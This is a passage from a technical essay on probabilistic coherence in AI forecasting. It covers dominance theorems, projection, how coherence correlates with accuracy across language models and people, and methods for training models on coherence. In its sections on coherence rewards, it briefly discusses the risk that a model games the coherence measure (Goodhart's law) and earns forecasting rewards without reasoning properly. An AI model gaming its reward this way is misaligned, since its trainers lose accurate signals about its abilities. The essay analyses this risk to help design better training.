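| Every non-trivial event built from four bins | 14 | 11 | 11/14 |

The last row is the design that Andrews and Sarkar used for stock returns. The probabilities of its four bins determine all 14 answers. Since those four must add up to 1, any three of them are enough to calculate the other 11 answers. If each answer has a typical error of 10 points, projection reduces it to about 4.6 points.

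The improvement comes from averaging. A 70% chance of not signing implies a 30% chance of signing, so the treaty forecaster has given two estimates of the same number, 40% and 30%. Projection takes their average, and the average of two independent estimates has half the expected squared error of either one. Asking 14 linked questions gives the trainer more estimates to combine.

The table counts only equations. An inequality such as "B is at least as likely as A" adds nothing when the answers already obey it, which they usually will if the true probabilities are far apart. When the answers break it, projection removes somewhat more than k/n.

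### Errors that agree with one another

The k/n calculation assumes that errors on different questions are independent, which is often a bad assumption for a language model. For an event and its negation, if the noise is equally large on both and the two errors have correlation r, the share removed is (1 + r)/2.

If r is close to 1, both answers err in the same direction, and projection removes almost all of the error. Suppose a model would correctly answer 40% and 60%, but an irrelevant note in the prompt adds 10 points to each answer. The answers become 50% and 70%, and projection moves them to the nearest coherent pair, which is the original 40% and 60%. The gut-feeling note in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment may have produced errors partly of this kind.

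If r is close to −1, a mistake on one answer comes with the opposite mistake on the other, and projection removes almost none of the error. This happens when the forecaster derives both answers from a single estimate of whether the treaty will be signed. If that estimate doesn't account for the collapse of talks, the probability of signing will be too high and the probability of not signing will be too low by the same amount, so the two will still add up to 100%.

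So projection corrects errors in how a forecaster turns its view of the world into separate answers, but not errors in the view itself. It may help a lot when a forecaster has good information about the treaty but gives inconsistent answers, because the averaging recovers that information. If the forecaster's view is mistaken but consistent, projection doesn't improve its accuracy, however many related questions the trainer asks.

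### How the guarantee shrinks

The guaranteed improvement is proportional to the square of the violation. If the probabilities given to an event and its negation add up to 110%, the guaranteed improvement is 0.005. It falls to 0.0002 at 102% and 0.00005 at 101%, so a violation one tenth as large guarantees one hundredth of the improvement.

We can use this to estimate how much improvement projection guarantees for the models that Andrews and Sarkar tested. If the arbitrage profit is d, the squared distance to the coherent set, summed over n answers, is between d² and nd², because at least one answer must move by d and none has to move further. Suppose there are 14 answers and the profit equals a model's average. For GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, the average profit was about 0.002, so the guaranteed improvement is at most 0.000004 per answer, while the models' average Brier scores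 were around 0.2. For Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent, the average profit was about 0.2, so the guaranteed improvement is between 0.003 and 0.04 per answer, which could matter.

A coherence reward is therefore most useful at the start of training, when the model's answers still violate coherence by large amounts. Once the answers are coherent, the theorem guarantees no further gain in accuracy and gives no way to choose between coherent sets of answers.

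### Does the choice of scoring rule matter?

The guarantee depends on the measure of accuracy. It fails, for example, for the unsquared distance between the probability and the outcome, which isn't a proper scoring rule. For answers of 40% that the treaty will be signed and 70% that it won't, the total distance is 1.3 if the treaty is signed and 0.7 if it isn't. These two totals add up to 2 for any pair of answers to a question and its negation, coherent or not, so a pair that does better than another in one outcome does exactly as much worse in the other. Coherent pairs therefore have no accuracy advantage under this measure.

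If a strictly proper scoring rule has jumps, there may be incoherent forecasts that no coherent forecast beats in every outcome. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, constructs such a rule for two possible outcomes. The scores of the coherent forecasts lie on two separate arcs, and an incoherent forecast can score in the gap between them, where no coherent forecast beats it in both outcomes. Pruss also finds the weakest condition that rules out such gaps. In other work, Pruss and Nielsen each proved that if a strictly proper rule is continuous, some coherent forecast beats each incoherent one in every outcome, even when the scores aren't simple sums.

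Few trainers would choose a scoring rule with jumps, but many use one with ties. If a trainer treats every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, as Turtel and colleagues do, reports of 0.1% and 0.01% get the same score. For rules like this, Predd and colleagues guarantee only that some coherent forecast scores at least as well as the incoherent one in every outcome, so removing the incoherence may not improve the score.

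A more serious objection is that, even if the rule should be continuous and strictly proper, there are many such rules, and they can favour different coherent forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) attributes this objection to Aaron Bronfman. A forecast that is certain to do better by one rule could do much worse by another. If both rules are legitimate, perhaps the forecaster is entitled to keep its incoherent forecast.

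Replacing incoherent answers with the nearest coherent ones under the logarithmic score guarantees a better logarithmic score, but it can worsen the Brier score. For example, if a forecaster gives 89% to an event and 1% to its negation, the nearest coherent answers are about 96.6% and 3.4% under the logarithmic score, and 94% and 6% under the Brier score. If the event doesn't happen, the logarithmic correction raises the summed Brier score from 1.77 to 1.87, where lower is better.

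For an event and its negation, the Brier choice avoids this conflict. The two answers give two estimates of each probability, and the Brier choice replaces them with their ordinary average. The summed logarithmic score improves in an outcome whenever the new probability for that outcome is higher than the geometric mean of the two old estimates, which the average of two different numbers always is. The answers 94% and 6% therefore score better than 89% and 1% under both rules, whether or not the event happens.

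I also think the objection matters less in training than in philosophy, because a trainer picks a scoring rule in advance and can measure incoherence with the distance that matches it. The arbitrage metric of Paleka and colleagues already does this for the logarithmic score. The guaranteed profit of 0.011 against the treaty forecaster is also the amount by which the forecaster's summed logarithmic score is sure to improve.

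### Is the nearest coherent forecast the right one?

Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. He correctly gives 20% to heads but also gives 20% to tails, which should get 80%. The nearest coherent answers, 50% each, reduce his summed Brier score from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands, but they replace his correct answer for heads with a wrong one.

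The new answer can also lead to worse decisions. Konek offers Joshua a choice between two bets. The first pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and the second pays −1 for heads and 6 for tails. Joshua takes the second bet if he uses his original 20% for heads, but he takes the first if he uses 50%. At a 20% chance of heads, the second bet is worth 4.6 on average and the first is worth 3.8.

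The best answers are 20% and 80%, with an expected summed score of 0.32. Yet they don't dominate Joshua's original answers, because they would score 1.28 if the coin landed heads. Konek quotes the philosopher James Joyce's reply that being dominated by 50% and 50% shows something is wrong with Joshua's answers, but that he should go back to his evidence rather than adopt 50% and 50%. I find this reply convincing as a defence of the theorem, but it weakens the case for coherence rewards, because they don't take the evidence into account.

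A trainer with some idea of which answers are more reliable can do better than plain projection. Suppose the treaty forecaster's errors on the direct question have a quarter of the variance of its errors on the negated one, and the two are independent. The best combination then gives its 40% four times as much weight as the 30% implied by the other answer, giving 38%. The new pair, 38% and 62%, has a lower expected error than 35% and 65%, but it is no longer guaranteed to beat the original under the ordinary Brier score. If the treaty isn't signed, the summed score worsens from 0.250 to 0.289. The guarantee returns if the trainer also counts the direct question four times in the score, because Predd and colleagues' theorem allows a different scoring rule for each question.

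Reconciliation methods make this choice explicit. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) starts with forecasts of 1.5 and 5.6 for two series and 8.7 for their total. Ordinary projection spreads the discrepancy evenly and gives 2.03, 6.13 and 8.17. Minimum-trace reconciliation, which accounts for the variances and correlations of the errors, gives 1.72, 6.09 and 7.80. It changes the total the most because the example assumes the total has the largest errors. *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (2024) describes the optimality of this method for initially unbiased forecasts as the central result of the field.

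A trainer has to know how large the errors are to use such weights, and normally learns this by comparing past forecasts with outcomes. For questions about 2050, the trainer would have to assume that the error patterns are the same as on short-range questions. Without any outcomes, equal weights are a reasonable default, but the laws of probability give no reason to prefer them.

### Where the guarantee doesn't apply

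The geometric proof above relies on a convex set, so it doesn't carry over directly to conditional questions. The rule that P × (Q given P) = (P and Q) involves a product, which makes the coherent set curved, and the average of two coherent sets of answers may be incoherent. De Finetti's original definitions include conditional forecasts, as Schervish and colleagues show, by leaving a forecast out of the sum when its condition isn't met. But a trainer can't assume that the closest coherent answers to conditional questions will dominate the original ones.

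The theorem also assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an extreme case in which someone reads the forecaster's mind and controls the event. This person makes the event happen if the forecaster gives exactly 80% to it and 10% to its negation, and otherwise chooses the outcome that makes the forecast less accurate. The forecaster is then better off staying incoherent. A published forecast about a treaty could slightly influence the outcome if the negotiators read it, but the forecasts a model makes privately during training could not.

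Another problem arises if the importance of a question depends on what happens. A government might care about the accuracy of its treaty forecast only if a war breaks out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ben Levinstein's result that a score that weights questions this way is no longer strictly proper and that the dominance argument fails for it.

### From projection to training

Dragonevskiy concludes from the projection inequality that a penalty on arbitrage profit doesn't conflict with accuracy at the optimum. The inequality supports this for a procedure that moves each set of answers to the nearest coherent one. But a coherence reward also gives the full reward to coherent sets that are further away. Moving the treaty forecaster to 40% and 60% worsens its summed Brier score if the treaty isn't signed, and moving it to 30% and 70% worsens the score if the treaty is signed.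 Coherent answers improve on the original in both cases only if they put the probability of signing between about 34.8% and 35.4%.

Reducing incoherence slightly can be enough to guarantee a small gain in accuracy. De Bona and Staffel (2017) show in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy, provided that the measure of incoherence suits the measure of accuracy. One such way is to move part of the way along the straight line to the projection. For example, moving Joshua's forecasts from 20% and 20% to 21% and 21% lowers the summed score from 0.68 to 0.668, whatever the outcome.

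However, training changes a model's parameters, which affect all of its answers at once, so the answers to any one group of questions need not move along that straight line. Some of Dragonevskiy's own models became coherent but less accurate when he trained them without a proper score on the same questions, and he notes that his claim assumes such a score.

Accuracy may also conflict with coherence when a forecaster changes its method. *Accuracy and Coherence*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that changes to a reasoning process that make its judgements more accurate often make them less coherent after a point. This is compatible with the dominance theorem, which compares finished sets of answers. If a forecaster switched to a method that uses more evidence on each question but treats related questions differently, its answers could become more accurate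 and less coherent, even though projecting them would improve them a little further.

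## Whether more coherent forecasters are more accurate

The dominance theorem guarantees only a small gain in accuracy from removing incoherence. Comparisons between forecasters suggest a much stronger link. Language models that violate the laws of probability less also tend to have better Brier scores, and several studies find the same in people. This correlation has several possible causes, and not all of them support the conclusion that making a model more coherent will make it more accurate.

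### Violations and Brier scores across models

Paleka and colleagues measured coherence and accuracy on questions that resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. They used 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. For each forecaster, they calculated the average violation on each check and the average Brier score, then correlated the two across forecasters. A model prompted to reason first and the same model prompted to answer directly count as two forecasters. They excluded any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, because including these would have unfairly strengthened the case that coherence and accuracy are correlated.

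Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Arbitrage metric, platform questions | Arbitrage metric, news questions | Frequentist metric, platform questions | Frequentist metric, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
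| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Cond and CondCond, which test chains of conditional probabilities, predict accuracy well on both sets of questions. Negation predicts it fairly well on the platform questions but not at all on the news questions. One reason Cond predicts accuracy more consistently may be that passing it requires three separate answers to be consistent about how two events are connected, which is hard without understanding the events.

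These correlations come from only 14 forecasters on the platform questions and 12 on the news questions. With 12 forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8, and the interval for −0.36 also includes zero. These intervals are too narrow, because several of the forecasters share a model. The evidence for the conditional checks is stronger, since their correlations are high on both question sets and under both metrics.

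Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer relationship in their experiment on stock returns. Their rankings of fifteen models by arbitrage profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had a statistically clear difference in profit, but only 32 had a clear difference in Brier score.

The Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, probably because next-day stock returns are very hard to predict. Suppose returns follow a normal curve and a forecaster ignores the data, always giving the four bins 16%, 34%, 34% and 16% and adding these up for the other events. Its expected Brier score would be about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range, and its answers would be perfectly coherent. A model could therefore do well on both measures just by giving each bin its usual frequency. The correlation of 0.91 may mostly reflect which models apply sensible base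 rates consistently, and it is little evidence about questions where a forecaster needs specific knowledge.

Memorization could also have contributed. Andrews and Sarkar point out that several of the models have training data that extends past the dates in the sample. A model that had memorized a stock's return would give both accurate and coherent forecasts of it.

Incoherence also directly raises the Brier score, but by the previous section's estimate the effect is tiny except for the least coherent models, so it can't explain the ranking.

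### Larger conflicts and larger errors within one model

Models differ in many ways besides coherence, so Potash also compared different answers from the same model. His questions describe invented situations in which the true probability can be calculated exactly. In one, several news sources, each either careful or careless, have reported on whether a textile plant will close. The model sees the sources' track records. In separate queries, it gives the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a particular source is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless. The other three answers give a second estimate of the probability of closure, by the law of total probability.

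Potash measures the gap between the two estimates in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The treaty forecaster in an earlier example gave 40% for a signing by 2040, while its answers about the resumption of talks implied 35%, so its gap would be 0.21.

In all seven models that Potash tested, larger gaps were associated with larger errors in the direct answer. The rank correlation between gap and error ranged from 0.40 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol, over 130 cases per model. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. The ratios for the two most coherent models are uncertain because GPT-6.1 Sol had only two gaps above 0.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had only four.

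Potash notes that part of this relationship is arithmetic. If two estimates of the same probability differ by 1 in log-odds, at least one must be wrong by 0.5 or more. To estimate the size of this effect roughly, we can assume that the two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance. The direct answer's error then contributes half of the variance of the gap, and the correlation between the squared error and the squared gap is exactly 0.5. Potash's rank correlations are a different statistic but about as large, so they could arise without any deeper connection between coherence and knowledge.

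The gap is still a useful warning, because anyone can calculate it without knowing the truth. A small gap is less informative, since even when it was at most 0.1, the models' average errors were between 0.21 and 0.41, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Some of this error came from questions that described frequencies with words like "usually", which a model has to turn into numbers.

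Models with equal coherence can also differ a lot in accuracy. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26, but their average errors were 0.41 and 0.73. When Potash reworded the questions, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, while more of Gemini's kept the same direction. Averaging over several wordings would therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence but leave more of Gemini's, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the two models differ in this way.

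A large gap also doesn't show which estimate to correct. For Gemini, the estimate implied by the other answers was closer to the truth in 64% of the cases with large gaps, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 it was closer in only 28%. Over all cases, the implied estimate was closer between 39% and 49% of the time, depending on the model. Replacing every direct answer with the implied one would make a model's answers coherent, but it would worsen more answers than it improved.

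### Coherence in human forecasters

Early studies of people found no consistent relationship between coherence and accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, argue that these studies had too few participants to detect one. The studies also averaged coherence errors so that probabilities summing to more than 100% could cancel those summing to less. Later work found correlations, including one for predictions about the 2011 baseball season. Superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of participants in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, did better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed a questionnaire that tests how well people understand and apply the rules of probability.

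Researchers have used this relationship to combine forecasts from many people. They ask each person about at least two logically related statements, replace the answers with the nearest coherent ones, and average the adjusted answers, giving more weight to people whose answers moved less. In one version, the weight is e^(−βd), where d is the distance the answers moved and a larger β means a heavier penalty for incoherence. If two people's answers moved by 0.1 and 0.5, the more coherent person gets about 1.5 times as much weight when β is 1, and about 55 times as much when β is 10. The method doesn't need a record of anyone's past accuracy, so it would also work for questions about 2050.

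*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) tested the method on 58 students, who answered questions on 60 general-knowledge topics. For one topic, they gave the probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Adjusting and weighting the answers improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied a weighted version to nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than adjustment alone did.

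Collins and colleagues reanalysed the students' data, together with a study in which 2,858 people estimated probabilities from statistical information. They made everyone's answers coherent before calculating any averages, so any further improvement from the weights had to come from favouring the right people. They propose two explanations for it:

- In tasks where the correct answer is itself a probability calculation, following the rules directly produces better answers.
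- In general-knowledge tasks, coherence is a clue that someone knows the fact. A student who knows that Armstrong was first can answer all four questions from that knowledge, while a student who is guessing may guess differently each time.

The treaty forecast is closer to the general-knowledge case, because applying the rules correctly doesn't tell anyone whether the talks will succeed. Coherence on one task also only weakly predicted accuracy on another, and the steepest weights sometimes made the combined answers less accurate. Collins and colleagues measured accuracy by the unsquared distance from the truth, which rewards rounding towards certainty, so some of the advantage they found on general-knowledge questions could come from coherent people giving more extreme answers. This doesn't apply to the original analysis by Karvetski and colleagues, who used the Brier score.

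How researchers make answers coherent also affects accuracy. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), participants forecast an opponent's action directly and also answered questions about its parts. The researchers then recombined those answers using four formulas. Three formulas gave better Brier scores than the direct forecasts. The fourth also enforced consistency but gave worse scores, which the paper attributes to its very extreme probabilities.

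Some psychologists doubt that coherence matters much. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the literature for evidence that people are harmed by incoherent decisions, such as a patient reacting differently to a 90% success rate for an operation than to a 10% failure rate. According to *Does Logically Incoherent Decision-Making Really Have Negative Consequences?*, a summary of their work, Gigerenzer concludes that the findings don't support the usual assumption of harm, and that definitions of rationality should take more account of context. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied beliefs about PSA testing, a blood test for prostate cancer, and found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to economic loss.

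These results concern whether incoherence harms people's decisions, not whether it is a sign of inaccurate forecasts. Few people ever meet a trader who bets against all their inconsistent beliefs, so they can be incoherent without losing money that way. A lack of evidence that incoherence is harmful doesn't show that it is harmless. Still, someone who needs accurate beliefs may benefit more from gathering facts than from making existing beliefs consistent.

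### What outcome training does to coherence

If better knowledge of the world makes forecasts more coherent, training a model on outcomes should reduce its violations even without a coherence reward. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) provides a test. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on about 52,000 open-ended questions from the news, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. For each question, the model gave one answer and a probability that it was correct, and the reward combined correctness with a version of the Brier score. They also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions, scored only with the Brier score.

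The training made the model more accurate and better calibrated. The researchers then ran the ten checks by Paleka and colleagues on questions that resolve by 2028. The table shows how much the average violation changed on some of the checks and overall.

| Check | Change in arbitrage metric | Change in frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|
| And | −75% | −42% |
| Consequence | −67% | −39% |
| Paraphrase | −33% | −17% |
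| Cond | −15% | −2% |
| CondCond | −3% | +1% |
| Or | −12% | +28% |
| Negation | +46% | +37% |
| All ten combined | −15% | −4% |

The main text of the paper gives much larger overall improvements, 44% and 19%, which don't match these detailed results.

Outcome training improved coherence somewhat, but unevenly. The two conditional checks, which had best predicted accuracy across models, barely improved under the frequentist metric even though the model's forecasts got better. This result comes from a single model, and other training runs might change different checks, but it suggests that the pattern across models doesn't show what will happen when a trainer improves one model.

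Consistency on negation may have got worse because the model was trained on open-ended questions. Its answers to these are usually wrong, so it learns to give low probabilities. If it does the same on yes-or-no questions, it could give probabilities that are too low to both an event and its negation. This is only a guess, because the size of a violation doesn't show whether the two probabilities add up to more or less than 100%.

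### Why coherence and accuracy go together

One likely reason for the correlation across forecasters is general ability. A more capable model reads questions more carefully, makes fewer arithmetic mistakes and knows more about the world, so it may be both more coherent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result. They also correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The correlations were 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, lower than the 0.85 and 0.66 for the combined frequentist metric. Coherence may therefore provide some information about accuracy that an exam score doesn't, but with so few forecasters the difference could be due to chance.

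Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, analysed two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that people's intelligence consistently predicted their accuracy.

Another reason is that agreement between separate answers can itself be evidence. Philosophers have studied this with witnesses, using "coherence" more broadly to mean how well a set of reports fits together. Suppose there is a 30% chance that negotiators have secretly agreed on a treaty, and two diplomats each report a deal. A partly reliable diplomat reports a deal with 80% probability if there is one and 20% if there isn't. An unreliable diplomat reports a deal half the time either way. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a deal after each report.

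| Diplomats | After one report | After two reports that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Partly reliable and independent | 63% | 87% |
| Partly reliable, but the second repeats the first | 63% | 63% |
| Unreliable and independent | 30% | 30% |

Agreement between the diplomats makes their claim more probable only if each knows something about the negotiations and the second isn't just repeating the first. Even under these conditions, when reports have different contents, no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Erik Olsson shows this in *Against Coherence* (2005), as do Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003).

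Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a treaty will be signed and a 60% chance that it won't. If the model considered the two questions separately and drew on some real knowledge for each, the fact that its answers add up to 100% is a reason to trust both. It isn't a reason if the model knows nothing about the treaty or calculated the second answer from the first. Asking the questions in separate queries doesn't make the answers independent, because they come from the same model with the same training.

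### When coherence becomes the target

A coherence reward changes the conditions that made coherence a useful sign of accuracy. In the previous section, we split a forecaster's squared error into an incoherent part, which projection removes, and a coherent part, which it leaves. Suppose ordinary training reduces both parts in proportion, so the coherent part is four times as large as the incoherent part in every model.

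| Model | Incoherent part | Coherent part | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Strong | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Weak, after coherence training | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Among the first three models, the incoherent part predicts the total error perfectly. Suppose a trainer then rewards the weak model for coherence until its violations disappear, without teaching it anything about the world. Its error falls from 0.20 to 0.16, still more than three times the strong model's, but a ranking by coherence would now put it first. The result could be worse than this, because training may also increase the coherent part of the error.

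Coherence predicted accuracy in the untrained models because they had not been rewarded for coherence. A model that answered related questions consistently usually did so because it understood the events well. A coherence reward encourages any method that makes the answers agree, including methods that don't require this understanding. Paleka and colleagues describe this as a risk that the model will "Goodhart" the measure, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

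Similarly, Collins and colleagues found that coherence weighting worked less well when the questions were asked in a way that made it trivial for people to be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar got nearly coherent answers by asking a model all 14 questions in one query, but an outsider who saw only those answers would learn very little about how well the model understood the stock.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a forecaster more coherent would make it more accurate. For each question, their system wrote related questions, asked GPT-4o-mini all of them, and adjusted the answers to make them consistent. It could repeat this process on the adjusted answers up to four times. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks that the system used, and repeating the process improved them further. But they didn't reliably become more coherent on other checks, and their Brier scores didn't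 reliably improve, despite the strong correlation between coherence and accuracy across forecasters. The experiment adjusted the answers without training the model, so a coherence reward might have different effects.

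## Turning violations into a training signal

To train on a violation, a trainer has to convert it into a change in the model's parameters. Training on outcomes scores each forecast separately, but a violation involves a group of answers, so the trainer also needs a way to divide it among them.

### One training step

With an update added, one round of the procedure that Andrews proposes looks like this:

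1. The trainer samples a group of questions with known logical relations, such as whether a treaty will be signed by 2040 and whether it won't.
2. The model answers each question in a separate session, giving 40% and 70%.
3. The trainer computes the violation. Here the answers exceed 100% by 10 points.
4. The trainer assigns each answer a share of the violation.
5. The training algorithm changes the parameters to make such violations smaller, and the next round starts with new questions.

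### A penalty on the probabilities

The simplest update is possible when the forecast is a smooth function of the parameters, for example when the trainer reads it from the probability that the model gives to "yes" as the next word. If a is the answer for signing and n the answer for not signing, a suitable penalty is

penalty = (a + n − 1)²

The penalty's slope with respect to each answer is 2(a + n − 1), which is 0.2 when the answers are 40% and 70%. Gradient descent moves parameters in the direction that lowers the penalty, so it pushes both answers down until they add up to 100%.

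For larger groups, the trainer can use the arbitrage profit as the penalty. If there is only one best Dutch book, the profit's slope with respect to answer i is −bᵢ, where bᵢ is the trader's stake on event i in that Dutch book. Training then raises the probabilities of events the trader bets on, lowers those of events the trader bets against, and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example from Andrews and Sarkar with 14 answers about one stock, the trader bet on three events, so this penalty would correct only those three answers. Penalizing the squared distance to the coherent set spreads the correction over more answers. The slope is 2(pᵢ − cᵢ), where cᵢ is answer i after projection onto the coherent set, so training moves every answer that projection would move.

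Neither penalty can be applied directly to a model that reasons in writing and then states "40%", because the model samples that text word by word and gradients can't pass through the sampling step.

### One reward for the whole group

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for the finished text. Pres and colleagues propose using the consistency of the group as the reward:

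reward = −violation(y₁, …, yₙ)

update = (reward − average reward) × Σᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model writes answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, and ∇ is the direction in parameter space that increases the expression after it. If a group of answers is more coherent than average, the update makes every answer in it more likely. Pres and colleagues compare this to a cooperative game with one player per question, in which all players receive the same reward.

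The shared reward slows learning. If thirteen of fourteen answers are fine and one is far off, training makes all fourteen less likely. The trainer can get a more precise signal by sampling several answers to one question while keeping the other thirteen answers fixed, but this requires more model calls.

### Training on coherent answers

A trainer can also make the answers coherent first and then train the model to reproduce them:

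1. Collect the answers p₁, …, pₙ in separate sessions.
2. Compute the nearest coherent answers c₁, …, cₙ.
3. Fine-tune the model to answer cᵢ to question i, for example by minimising Σᵢ(pᵢ − cᵢ)² with the targets held fixed.

Training on fixed targets gives the same first update as the squared-distance penalty, since both have the slope 2(pᵢ − cᵢ), but it also lets the trainer use ordinary supervised fine-tuning on text. This is difficult when the text includes the model's reasoning. If the model reasoned its way to 40% and the target is 35%, the trainer has to either attach 35% to an argument for 40% or ask for a new argument.

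Filtering keeps the reasoning intact. The trainer samples many groups of answers, discards the incoherent groups and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Pres and colleagues say that earlier work most often used a single round of this, and they suggest repeating it with the updated model.

Paleka and colleagues imagine a more ambitious version modelled on AlphaZero, the game-playing program that learned by imitating the results of its own search. A compute-intensive procedure would correct the forecaster's answers, the forecaster would train on the corrected answers, and the process would repeat with the improved forecaster.

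### An adversary that looks for bets

Once a model answers most random groups coherently, random questions produce little to learn from. Andrews suggests having a second model propose new problems on the basis of earlier penalties. Paleka and colleagues suggest an adversary too, mainly to stop the forecaster from doing well on a fixed list of checks without becoming more coherent in general. If θ stands for the forecaster's parameters and x for the group of questions, the two models play the game

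min over θ, max over x, of violation(θ, x)

The adversary gains what the forecaster loses. This setup changes which questions the forecaster trains on, but the trainer still has to choose one of the update methods above.

### How strictly to enforce coherence

Pres and colleagues give three general ways to combine coherence with another training objective, L(θ). Their consistency function φ is 0 when the answers are consistent and −1 when they aren't, and E[φ] is its average over the model's sampled answers.

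| Form | What the trainer maximises |
|---|---|
| Hard constraint | L(θ), subject to E[φ] = 0 |
| Penalty | L(θ) + λE[φ] |
| Posterior regularisation | L(θ) − min over q in Q of KL(q ‖ p_θ) |

In the last row, p_θ is the model's distribution over answers, Q is the set of distributions that never produce an inconsistent group, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. (The paper prints a plus sign before this term, but a trainer who is maximising has to subtract the distance.)

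The treaty example shows how the hard constraint and the penalty differ. Suppose L is the squared distance from the original answers, and the penalty is λ(a + n − 1)². The hard constraint then gives the projection, 35% and 65%. With λ = 1, the penalty gives about 36.7% and 66.7%, which sum to 103.3%. With λ = 10, the sum is 100.5%. A smaller λ changes the answers less but leaves more incoherence.

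Language models can't easily learn under a hard constraint, and Pres and colleagues suggest enforcing it at inference time by discarding answers that violate it. This requires asking the model the related questions every time. Posterior regularisation results in the same filtering. Of all the distributions that never produce an inconsistent group of answers, the closest to the model's own is that distribution with the inconsistent groups removed, and filtering samples from it.

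All three forms include L(θ), which Pres and colleagues say is meant to prevent trivial solutions. L(θ) can be a score on known answers or a measure of closeness to an earlier version of the model. The second option needs no outcomes but preserves that version's errors.

Andrews reaches a similar position from decision theory. By de Finetti's theorem, a penalty of zero means that no further test of the same answers could find them incoherent. But the theorem allows those answers to come from any probability distribution, so Andrews treats the penalty as "measurement and regularization, not a standalone objective". A trainer needs separate signals for coherence and calibration, because a model can be calibrated on many events without being coherent, and vice versa.

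Lee and colleagues start from outcome training and reach the same combination. They point out that a model can earn rewards without learning to reason properly more easily in forecasting than in other kinds of reinforcement learning, for instance by guessing correctly on a yes-or-no question. They propose supplementing the outcome reward with auxiliary rewards, and Andrews includes consistency among these.

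### Which answer was the mistake

Suppose the treaty has a 30% chance of being signed by 2040. The forecaster's 40% for signing is then too high, and its 70% for not signing is correct. The penalty lowers both answers by 5 points, to 35% and 65%, which halves the error in the first and makes the second wrong by 5 points. If the true chance were 40%, the 70% would be the mistake, but the penalty would make the same changes because it depends only on the sum of the two answers, which is still 110%.

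In a real model, the two answers usually move by different amounts, for reasons that may have nothing to do with accuracy. Many models compute a probability by applying a logistic function to an internal score, and this function is nearly flat close to 0% and 100%. If separate parameters control the two answers, one gradient step moves each probability in proportion to [p(1 − p)]². The less extreme answer therefore moves further, even if it was the more accurate one. For answers of 99% and 11%, the first step moves the 11% about a hundred times as far as the 99%, and the pair ends up near 99% and 1%.

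Reinforcement learning has the same problem in another form. Suppose the model gives signing a probability of 40% in half of its attempts and 30% in the other half, and gives not signing 60% or 70% equally often. Each answer then conflicts with the answer to the other question half of the time, so all of them earn the same average reward and training doesn't favor any of them. Filtering out the incoherent pairs doesn't help either. It leaves equal numbers of 40/60 and 30/70 pairs, and a model that trains on these but answers each question separately will keep giving every answer as often as before.

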